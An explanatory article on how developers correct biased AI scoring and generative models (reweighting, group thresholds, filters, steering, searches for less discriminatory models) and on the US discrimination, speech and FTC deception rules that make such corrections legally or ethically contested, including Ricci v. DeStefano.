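# When correcting an AI model's outputs becomes legally or ethically suspect

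## How model outputs are corrected and which rules a correction can break

Developers often change an AI model because they have found that it causes harm, and the changed model can then draw complaints of its own. In 2021 Amsterdam began trying to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud, and it revised the model when tests showed bias. The revised model still showed biases in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

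A correction is a deliberate change to a model's training, scoring or output, made to remove behaviour that somebody judges harmful. Critics attack corrections as discrimination against the people they disadvantage, censorship, deception of users, or political bias. Google was accused of political bias in 2024, when its Gemini image generator added racial diversity to historical scenes where it was inaccurate. Most of the litigation is American, and much of the relevant American law changed during 2026.

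A model can cause harm that prompts a correction even if nobody intended the harm. Stanford HAI's *A Legal Approach to "Affirmative Algorithms"* (2020) describes an Amazon model for reviewing résumés that did not distinguish between men and women. Because the company had hired very few engineers from women's colleges, the model learned to mark down applications that mentioned those colleges. The college had become a proxy, a piece of data that stands in for a trait the model is not given. Amazon discarded the model, but other developers try to repair theirs.

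### Four kinds of correction

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts before the model is trained. A model that ranks job applicants learns from the records of past applicants, and if the firm mostly hired men, being male is correlated with being hired in those records. The developer gives more weight to some records, such as those of women who were hired and men who were not, until group and outcome are no longer correlated. The developer does not adjust any individual applicant's score afterwards, but the weights do depend on each past applicant's group.

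Group-specific thresholds apply later, when the operator turns scores into decisions. The model scores everyone by the same method, but the operator sets a different passing score for each group. If a lender approved women at 640 and men at 660, a woman with a score of 650 would get the loan and a man with the same score would be refused. This correction treats people differently by group more openly than any other.

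An output filter is a rule, or a second model trained to sort acceptable material from unacceptable, that blocks or rewrites a model's text or pictures before the user sees them. The filter does not change the underlying model's tendencies.

Persona steering means shaping a model's character, tone or stance, and it can happen at several stages. A developer can do it in training by rewarding one manner of answering over another. It can also work through a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, or by altering the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while producing an answer. Users usually see none of this.

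Reweighting and separate thresholds are mostly used on models that score people for a job, a loan or a fraud check, while filters and steering are mostly used on models that generate text and images. Discrimination law is therefore the main legal basis for challenging corrections to scoring models, whereas disputes about chatbots concern speech and deception. This division has exceptions, and the US government's newest theory applies to both groups.

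### Discrimination

Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An employer who throws away every application from a woman commits it. An employer who adds points to women's scores to make up for a biased model may also commit it, since a good motive does not by itself make the treatment lawful. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' test because no African-American candidate would have won promotion.

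An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate, if a neutral rule falls harder on one group and business need does not justify it. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of a job that requires workers to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude far more women than men, and it is lawful only if the business needs it. Even then, an employer can lose by refusing a less discriminatory alternative, which for AI means another model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. According to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, the Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The same Act, however, forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which would be the most direct way to even out unequal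 results.

The four-fifths rule is the usual rule of thumb for deciding whether a gap between groups needs investigation. It flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's. Suppose an AI screener passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 35/50, or 70%, of the men's, so the rule flags the screener. The flag doesn't establish discrimination, and the employer can still show that the screener measures something the job requires. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though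 other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the plan went to the White House for review.

The federal challenge extends beyond the guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law, told the EEOC that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the agency interprets and applies them. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, will no longer bring disparate-impact cases either, on the ground that they effectively make companies decide by race. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM that the June opinion was a significant shift in the federal position but not a change in the statute. Workers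 can still bring their own suits under it.

The constitutional rule of equal protection binds governments, while private employers and lenders are governed by statutes. When a public university or a city agency classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few racial classifications survive this test. Classifications by sex face a somewhat milder one. The Supreme Court struck down a 20-point boost that the University of Michigan gave to applicants from under-represented groups, and the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Stanford HAI that the usual adjustments to algorithms "come very close" to it. Ho suggests relying on an older line of government contracting cases, in which courts accepted explicit preferences if the agency could document its own past discrimination and kept the size of the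 preference in line with the evidence.

The Constitution can still affect a private company indirectly. If a statute pushes employers to monitor their numbers by race, the statute is government action, and someone can argue that it violates equal protection. The Supreme Court avoided that question in the New Haven case. Justice Scalia, concurring, warned of a coming "war between disparate impact and equal protection". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, cited his remark on the day the Office of Legal Counsel published its opinion.

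### Speech, deception and neutrality

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so a firm does not violate it when its chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, even if the refusal is wrong. A law ordering the firm to drop or add a refusal would raise a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects a speaker's editorial judgement about what to include, exclude and emphasise, and limits the government's power to compel speech. How far a model's output counts as anyone's speech is unsettled, and the answer probably depends on the use. An essay has a much stronger claim to protection than a credit score. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, told the FTC in July that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and that others are not.

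The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive trade practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the Commission's long-standing three-part test for deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer; and it must be material, meaning that it bears on what the consumer chooses to do. Bias as such is not part of the test, so on an ordinary reading, a developer who tells users plainly what a model is tuned to do has not deceived them, even if the model is very biased.

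The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released as a draft on 7 July with comments due by the end of the month, proposes to apply the test to corrections. It covers deliberate steering toward objectives that users did not ask for and would not expect, but not unintentional model errors. The draft also covers scoring models, because the Commission worries that a developer might quietly alter outputs about hiring or lending to reduce the risk of a disparate-impact claim. A company that did not disclose such an adjustment could face a consumer protection case, even if a civil rights lawyer would have recommended the change.

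No general American law requires a private company's model to be neutral, but neutrality can be a condition of a sale. Arnold & Porter note that Executive Order 14319 bars federal agencies from procuring models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", so developers must meet that standard to sell to them. A company can also take on a duty of neutrality by advertising an unbiased assistant, because that promise is a representation subject to Section 5. Otherwise neutrality is a norm, and users who resent a breach can leave but have no legal claim.

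### Legal doubt and ethical doubt

Alice Xiang, who wrote a paper with Ho on these conflicts, said it was striking "how much of the machine-learning literature is legally suspect". A correction is legally suspect, which is weaker than illegal, when there is a serious argument that a court would strike it down or hold its maker liable. It is ethically suspect when it wrongs or misleads somebody, even if it is lawful. For example, a company that gives its chatbot a hidden political slant, having never promised balance, may be acting lawfully and still be treating its users badly. Conversely, a lower passing score for a group whose ability the model underrates may be fairer, but an employer could lose a lawsuit for using it.

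Measurement does not settle the ethical question, as a dispute over COMPAS showed. American courts use this software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The maker replied that Black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended equally often. Both claims were accurate. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, Nachbar follows the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in treating the choice between such measures as a moral question that mathematics cannot settle.

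Nachbar argues that discrimination law does not make that choice either. On this account, the law is a side constraint, which rules out certain ways of reaching a decision but does not require anyone to maximise fairness. Nachbar concludes that rejecting an old model because its results are lopsided and adopting a new one are separate decisions with different legal requirements, and that developers who keep them apart have more room than other scholars suppose. This view is much more hopeful than Xiang's, but New Haven is an awkward case for it, because the city lost over its rejection of a test that candidates had already taken.

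### Corrections that a government demands

Governments sometimes require developers to correct a model's outputs. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide which users received housing ads. Under the settlement, Meta gave up one advertising tool for housing and built the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to reduce racial and other disparities in who gets the ads. The Justice Department later announced an agreement on targets that put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. It is less clear whether the remedy helped anyone find a home. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) concluded that the settlement's terms allow a fix that does not meaningfully widen access. In June 2026,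 when the oversight was due to end, the department declared that the EEOC's guidelines push employers into racial discrimination.

If Meta had built the system on its own initiative, only statutes would have applied to it. When a government orders a correction, the order itself can also be challenged as a racial classification or as compelled speech. The company may also face conflicting demands from two governments. When the FTC (2026) announced its draft, it said that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. Under the draft, wanting to comply with state law is no defence to deception. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both governments.

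These rules have led to four positions on corrections. The first, which is close to the reasoning of the Office of Legal Counsel, is that a correction that takes account of race or sex is itself discrimination, even when its purpose is to undo bias. The second is that correcting a biased model is lawful and sometimes required. Defenders of disparate-impact law supply the basis for this view, among them the former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. The third, on which the FTC's draft rests, is that steering a model toward aims its users do not know about deceives them. The fourth, argued in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), is that shaping what a model produces is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects from the government.

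## What reweighting, separate thresholds and blind training do to each applicant

Whether a correction discriminates depends partly on what it does to individual applicants. Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants. It hired 300 of the 600 in group A (50%) and 100 of the 400 in group B (25%). B's rate is half of A's, far below the 80% threshold in the four-fifths rule. A model that reproduces this pattern will fill the next 400 places with about 300 people from A and 100 from B.

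The records don't show why the rates differ. Managers may have turned down able people in B, or fewer people in B may have had the skills for the job, or both. Each correction uses the same arithmetic whatever the cause, so it repairs an injustice where managers turned down able people but creates an error where the difference in skills was real.

### Reweighting

The standard formula appears in the work of Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. The developer gives each past applicant this weight:

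weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would fall into a combination, such as "B and hired", if group and outcome were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually does. For hired applicants in A, the weight is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8.

| Past applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
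| A, rejected | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| B, hired | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| B, rejected | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted hiring rate is 240 out of 600 in A and 160 out of 400 in B, or 40% in both. The developer trains the model on the weighted records, so a mistake about a hired applicant from B counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired applicant from A. For training methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others to match the weights. They also tested a method they call massaging, which, unlike reweighting, changes the recorded outcomes. In this example it would relabel 60 rejected people in B as hired and 60 hired people in A as rejected, starting with the borderline cases.

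Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 simulation rounds in which they trained models on the same data with and without reweighting. Where the two groups really differed, reweighting only halved the gap in positive predictions, for instance from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

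Reweighting can give two people with the same features different results if the model receives group membership as an input. Ionescu and colleagues show that when a logistic regression, a simple and common scoring model, includes group membership and fits the data well, the weights change the odds for everyone in a group by the same factor, moving the group's predicted rate toward the overall rate. In the example, the odds of being hired fall by a third for everyone in A and double for everyone in B. If the unweighted model gave one applicant from each group an even chance, the applicant from A would drop to 40% and the applicant from B would rise to 67%. The effect is close to that of separate thresholds, although nobody has set them.

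If the developer withholds group membership from the finished model, as Kamiran and Calders intended, two people with identical features always get the same score. The weights then affect scores through other features that correlate with group. The simulations did not cover that case, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may differ in it.

The smaller group gets the larger shift because the overall rate lies closer to the larger group's rate. This helps B, a small group with a low recorded rate, but it hurts a small group whose rate is high. Ionescu and colleagues had medical screening in mind, where a positive prediction brings care. When the minority group had the higher true rate of illness, the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the reduction in the gap in missed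 cases between the groups came from the minority group doing worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the harm to the minority group.

These simulations assumed the records were correct. If doctors had failed to diagnose many people in the minority group, its recorded rate would be too low, and the same weights might push the predictions in the right direction.

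### Separate thresholds

With group-specific thresholds, the firm keeps the same model but sets a separate pass mark for each group. Suppose the next 1,000 applicants resemble the last and the firm has 400 places. It raises the pass mark for A and lowers it for B until 40% of each group passes, which gives 240 places to A and 160 to B. Compared with the uncorrected model, 60 people in A lose a place and 60 in B gain one. The 60 who lose a place had the lowest scores among the 300 in A who would have passed, and the 60 who gain one had the highest scores among the 300 in B who would have failed. The other 880 applicants get the same result as before.

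An applicant from A and an applicant from B with the same features get different results if their score lies between the two pass marks. A firm that wanted only to satisfy the four-fifths rule could change fewer results. With 260 places for A and 140 for B, the selection rates would be 43.3% and 35%, a ratio of 81%, and 40 people in A would lose a place instead of 60.

Separate thresholds have a strong technical case. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) proved that no other method reaches a given gap between selection rates with higher accuracy, because separate thresholds change only the decisions about which the model was least certain. They also keep the ranking within each group, so nobody in B loses a place to a lower-scoring member of B, and the firm can set them so that nobody in B is worse off. But the proof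 assumes that the firm knows each applicant's true probability of success, and Lipton and colleagues accept that unrepresentative data can make real estimates poor.

Kamiran and Calders had also treated separate cut-offs as the theoretical best, but set them aside because they wanted a model that doesn't use group membership when it scores a person. American employers have a more pressing reason to avoid separate cut-offs, which is the ban in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

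### Thresholds that equalise errors

Hiring 40% of each group makes most sense if the two groups are equally able. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raised two objections to equal selection rates as a goal. A firm could meet the goal by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. And if the groups differ in ability, the goal rules out even a model that makes no mistakes.

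They proposed a standard called equalised odds, which compares people who have the same true outcome. For hiring, it requires two equalities:

P(accepted | A, able) = P(accepted | B, able)

P(accepted | A, not able) = P(accepted | B, not able)

A weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires only that able people have the same chance in both groups.

Suppose the firm's old records were right, so that 300 people in A and 100 in B can do the job. The firm could fill its 400 places by accepting 70% of the able applicants and 20% of the others in each group, which gives 210 + 60 = 270 people from A and 70 + 60 = 130 from B. The model satisfies equalised odds but still fails the four-fifths rule, because B's selection rate of 32.5% is only 72% of A's rate of 45%. The firm could satisfy both, but only by choosing less accurately. If it accepted 60% of the able applicants and about 27% of the others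 in each group, it would take 260 people from A and 140 from B. B's selection rate would then be 81% of A's, but 40 fewer of the people hired would be able to do the job. The firm could also give up equalised odds and accept a larger share of B's weaker applicants than of A's.

A developer can usually achieve equal opportunity with one threshold per group, by lowering the pass mark for groups where too many able people fail. Equalised odds is harder, because one threshold has to equalise two error rates at once. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow two thresholds within a group. Everyone above the upper threshold passes, everyone below the lower one fails, and the system accepts people in between at random with a fixed probability. Two people in the same group with the same features can then get different results by chance, which an employer would probably struggle to explain to a rejected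 applicant.

Hardt and colleagues tested the standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a hypothetical lender that profits on borrowers who have at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared each rule with the highest profit the lender could make:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
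| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

A lender with no fairness rule would make the most profit by setting a different threshold for each race. Under a single threshold, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Equalised odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity did because the scores predicted repayment best for white applicants, and the lender had to judge every group only as accurately as the one it judged worst. Hardt and colleagues see some merit in the lender bearing this cost, because it can pay for better data and borrowers can't. But equalised odds also made it slightly harder for people in every group who would have repaid to get a loan.

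The standard depends on knowing who is able, which is a serious weakness in hiring because a firm never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. If managers wrongly turned down able people in B, a model can satisfy equalised odds on those records and still repeat the mistake. Hardt and colleagues say that the outcome data must be reliable. They also constructed two situations with identical statistics, so no test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish them. In one, the best score relies on group membership or a stand-in for it, and in the other it relies on a relevant fact such as income.

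### Blind-at-decision training

Some developers try to narrow the gap between groups without treating people differently by group. In blind-at-decision training, the developer uses group membership while building the model, often by adding a penalty for unequal selection rates, but the finished model never receives group membership as an input. Two people with the same features therefore always get the same score, whatever their group. Reweighting is one version of this method when group membership is withheld from the model.

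Lipton and colleagues, who call these methods disparate learning processes, argue that this guarantee is worth less than it seems. A model that can't use group membership can narrow the gap only through features that differ between the groups. If the other features predict group membership perfectly, a flexible enough model can infer it and in effect apply separate thresholds. If they predict it imperfectly, the model raises the scores of people who resemble B and lowers the scores of people who resemble A, including members of B who resemble A.

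They showed this first with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past hiring had depended only on experience, and men had 11 years on average while women had 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. Blind training nearly equalised the hiring rates, but it did so by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with less experience were hired.

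Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that no firm would knowingly score hair length, so they also used about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. Faculty had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. The researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections, then applied blind training to correct it. The remaining features, such as country and research interest, predicted gender only slightly better than guessing.

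On the half of the data held back for testing, the correction turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Most of those rejected were men, as expected from a correction in favour of women, but five were women whose applications looked more like men's. A measure meant to help women left these five worse off, and separate thresholds could have spared them.

Blind training also achieved less, raising the women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to at most 77.6%, which still fails the four-fifths rule. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. Lipton and colleagues found a similar pattern in five public datasets. In four of them, separate thresholds made the rates almost equal while matching the blind-trained model's accuracy. These experiments tested one blind method, which relies on approximations, so a better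 one might do somewhat better, but the proof that blind training can't beat separate thresholds applies to every blind method.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a further consequence of the admissions test. The correction favoured applicants in sub-fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who had gone into machine learning would be disadvantaged by that choice, and later applicants might learn to avoid the field. The correction could therefore strengthen the gender division between sub-fields that had helped to cause the gap.

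The same thing can happen in the example of 1,000 applicants. Separate thresholds move 60 places from A to B, which changes exactly 120 results. If blind training also gives some places to members of A who resemble B, and takes some from members of B who resemble A, it has to change more than 120 results to move the same 60 places.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A developer can also leave the records and the pass mark alone and look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. Such a model may exist because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records the developer samples and in what order the computer processes them. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about many individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity.

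A simple search goes as follows:

1. The developer measures the existing model's accuracy and selection rates, and sets the lowest accuracy that the business can accept.
2. It retrains the model many times, changing the random starting point, the sample of records, the features or the type of model.
3. It discards every candidate that falls below the accuracy limit.
4. It measures the gap between groups for each remaining candidate, using records that played no part in training, and picks the candidate with the smallest gap.
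5. It tests that candidate on another fresh set of records, because the smallest of 100 measured gaps is partly a matter of luck.
6. It decides whether further searching is worth the cost.

Suppose the firm finds an equally accurate model with which it hires 280 people from A and 120 from B. B's hiring rate rises from 50% to 64% of A's, which still fails the four-fifths rule. Everyone faces the same model and the same pass mark, so two people with the same features get the same result. But some people in A lose places they would have had under the old model, and the firm chose the new one by looking at group totals. Lawyers disagree about whether that choice is itself discrimination.

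Most searches retrain one type of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend also comparing different types, as a first step for organisations that lack the resources for long experiments. Several of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. They report that an earlier project of theirs cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy. That project built the fairness goal into training rather than only choosing among existing models.

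#### How often an alternative exists

In theory, a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates how good a model has to be before closing the gap between groups must make it worse. One version of the paper's measure of model quality is the share of able applicants the model accepts minus the share of unable applicants it accepts, so a perfect model scores 1.

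In the example, again assuming the old records were right, the best rule with equal selection rates would accept all 400 able applicants and 100 of B's other applicants. It would score 0.83, or 0.75 if the firm kept to 400 places. The model that accepted 70% of able applicants and 20% of the rest scores only 0.5. A rule with no gap could therefore easily match that model's score, so an employer could not defend the gap as necessary for accuracy.

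However, a firm may be unable to find such a rule, because the calculation assumes that the firm already knows which applicants are able. Laufer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether any better rule exists is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. They consider this a weak excuse for not searching, since a firm with full information could quickly get as close to the best rule as it liked.

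Practical tests gave mixed results. Researchers retrained models up to 100 times on two public datasets and picked the one with the smallest gap between groups. On an income dataset, the gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average retrained model's for one type of model and about one point smaller for another, which also performed slightly better. A third type lost some performance. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search brought no significant improvement.

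Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, ran a much larger test, training about 4 million models on income, employment and mortgage data. The highest and lowest disparities often differed by about 20%, while accuracy varied by less than 5% for almost every combination of dataset and model type. Choosing the model with the smallest disparity therefore usually reduced accuracy very little. The largest loss was for one type of mortgage model, where accuracy might fall by about 5%.

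Critics of compulsory searches object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. The firm specifies the cost of training another model and how much it values reducing the gap, then stops when the expected benefit of one more model falls below the cost. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on that benefit, which the firm could show to a court. In their tests, training another model brought almost no improvement after about 60 attempts, and in several cases after fewer than 10. Training all 4 million models on rented computers would have cost about $165.

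Those figures probably make searching look easier than it is for a bank. Hays and colleagues drew samples of 3,000 records, whereas a lender may have millions. The researchers expect larger datasets to produce models that differ less from one another, and each model would cost more to train. The evidence supports requiring a modest search, but it doesn't show how much a typical employer or lender would gain from one.

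#### Judging a search afterwards

A lawsuit makes it harder to compare a model with an alternative. By the time a rejected applicant sues, both sides can see how the model treated real applicants, and someone can almost always construct a model that would have looked better on those records. Laufer and colleagues give the absurd example of a rule that fits the old data perfectly and accepts every new applicant. They argue that a court should instead ask whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate, with a significantly smaller gap between groups, on people neither model has scored.

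A firm that searches in good faith will also often reject a model that would have treated B better, and the search can leave evidence of this. In the income test, the random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that looked least discriminatory during the search was the best of the 100 on new data less than 40% of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing firms for such rejections may be a mistake.

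Lenders have the most experience with these searches. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers in American finance. Every regulated lender they heard about had a team responsible for fair lending. These teams usually rank models by risk, check whether any input stands in for race or sex, and then test the riskiest models for disparate impact. They search for alternatives in widely varying ways.

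Black and colleagues say lenders do this work mainly because financial regulators can examine them without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints from workers. Since the interviews, one of those regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has removed disparate-impact liability from its main rule on credit discrimination, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute to include it.

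## The case that a group-aware correction is itself discrimination

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 60 people in group A lost a place because the firm used separate thresholds. The firm would have accepted any of them with the same score if they had belonged to group B. People who regard such corrections as discrimination point to those 60. Each applied as an individual, and the firm turned each down because of a trait that employers are legally required to ignore.

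Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids an employer to act against an individual because of that individual's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. On this view, the firm cannot answer a rejected applicant by pointing out that it hired 240 other people from A. It cannot plead good intentions either, since the applicant loses the same job whether the firm acted out of prejudice or a wish to help. The applicant probably did nothing to cause the bias in the firm's records, and the person who gets the job may never have suffered from it.

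People who hold this view also argue that a gap between groups doesn't prove anyone was wronged, so a firm that closes a gap without knowing its cause takes places from real people to remedy a wrong that may not have happened.

### The New Haven firefighters

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to write and run the exams. The consultants interviewed officers, rode along with them and gave questionnaires to most of the battalion chiefs, captains and lieutenants. They oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. A written paper counted for 60% of the mark and an oral exam for 40%, and two of the three assessors on every oral panel were members of minorities.

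Candidates had three months to study. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, did not yet know whether he had passed when he told the city that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and had spent more than $1,000 on the books and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape.

| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% |
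| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |

Every minority pass rate was below 60% of the white rate, so the exams failed the four-fifths rule. The ranking made the effect larger, because the city could fill each vacancy only from the three highest scorers left on the list. The ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant posts were all white, and those eligible for the seven captain posts were seven white candidates and two Hispanic ones. Later vacancies would have let the city consider at least three Black candidates for lieutenant.

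Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city's civil service board held five public meetings and then split two to two. Under its rules, the tie meant that the results did not stand, so nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and lost in the lower courts. The trial judge reasoned that the city had treated everyone alike, since candidates of every race would have to compete again.

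The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the lower court had considered the city's objective but ignored its conduct. However benevolent its aim, the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", which violated Title VII unless the city had a lawful justification.

The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify a race-based decision. The majority rejected that rule because Congress had banned both kinds of discrimination and wanted employers to comply without waiting for a lawsuit. It also rejected the city's proposal that a good-faith fear of liability should be enough, because it thought this would lead employers to discard sound tests and hire by quota. It instead adopted a standard from constitutional cases, under which an employer may take a race-based step to avoid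 disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

A gap in pass rates alone does not meet that standard, because it does not make an employer liable. The majority found the exams plainly job-related and saw no good evidence of an equally valid alternative. The city had not asked for the technical report on the exams' validity, though its contract provided for one.

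The majority's treatment of the alternatives matters most for AI, because two of them were changes to a scoring formula. Counting the written exam for 30% and the oral for 70% would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. But nobody had shown that this formula picked good officers equally well, and the majority added that switching to it might have been illegal. Rounding scores to the nearest whole number, so that more people tied for the top ranks, would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The majority ruled that out altogether, because the city would have adopted the rounding after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores. The last alternative, watching candidates handle simulated job tasks, rested on brief remarks by a competitor of the consultancy, who had not studied the exams in detail.

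Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had left out important facts. In the early 1970s Black and Hispanic people made up 30% of New Haven's population but 3.6% of its firefighters, and only one of the department's 107 officers was Black. By 2003 the lower ranks were much more diverse, but only one of 21 captains was Black. The 60/40 formula came from a two-decade-old union contract, and the city had never asked whether it could choose better officers another way. Nearby Bridgeport had given more weight to its oral exam, and minority firefighters there held a third of the lieutenant and captain posts.

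Ginsburg also argued that the firefighters had no vested right to promotion and that nobody else had been promoted in their place. She would have let an employer drop a test if it had good cause to believe that business necessity could not justify the test. She pointed to a 1987 case in which the Court let a county agency count sex as one factor when it promoted a woman over a man with a slightly higher interview score. The majority did not overrule that case.

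Ginsburg's dissent argues well that New Haven's exams were mediocre. It is less convincing on whether the city acted for that reason, since officials raised concerns only when they saw the results by race. Ginsburg predicted that the ruling would not last, but it has stood for 17 years, and the Court has since become more hostile to racial classifications.

### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

The ban that ruled out rounding is the clearest legal support for this position. When an employer uses a job-related test to choose people for a post or promotion, the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011) forbids it to adjust their scores, set them different cut-offs or change their results in any other way because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

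Group-specific thresholds are different cut-off scores. If the firm in the example uses its model's scores as a test and sets a lower pass mark for B, it breaks the rule as soon as it applies that mark. A rejected applicant does not have to show that he relied on the old pass mark. The subsection covers sex as well as race. It contains no exception for a good motive, a biased test, or a cut-off that corrects the model's errors, so it would also prohibit the thresholds that Hardt and colleagues designed to give equally able people the same chance.

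Under the New Haven ruling, an employer with strong evidence that a test is unlawful may discard it, but the ban apparently prevents the employer from keeping the test and rescoring it by race, even though rescoring would affect fewer people's results. The ban also rules out the most accurate way to close a gap between groups, and the remaining methods can harm members of the group they are meant to help.

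The subsection does not define a test, so an employer might argue that software for ranking résumés isn't one. Even if that argument succeeded, Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would still apply, and the next subsection makes it unlawful for race or sex to be even a motivating factor in an employment decision. Title VII covers only employment, so a lender with separate thresholds would instead be subject to credit law, which also prohibits treating applicants differently by race or sex.

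### From university admissions to other institutions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in choosing students. According to the challengers' expert, among applicants in the second-highest tenth by academic record, North Carolina admitted 83% of Black applicants, 58% of white applicants, and 47% of Asian applicants. Harvard staff used four facts about each applicant, including race, to trim the list of provisional admissions.

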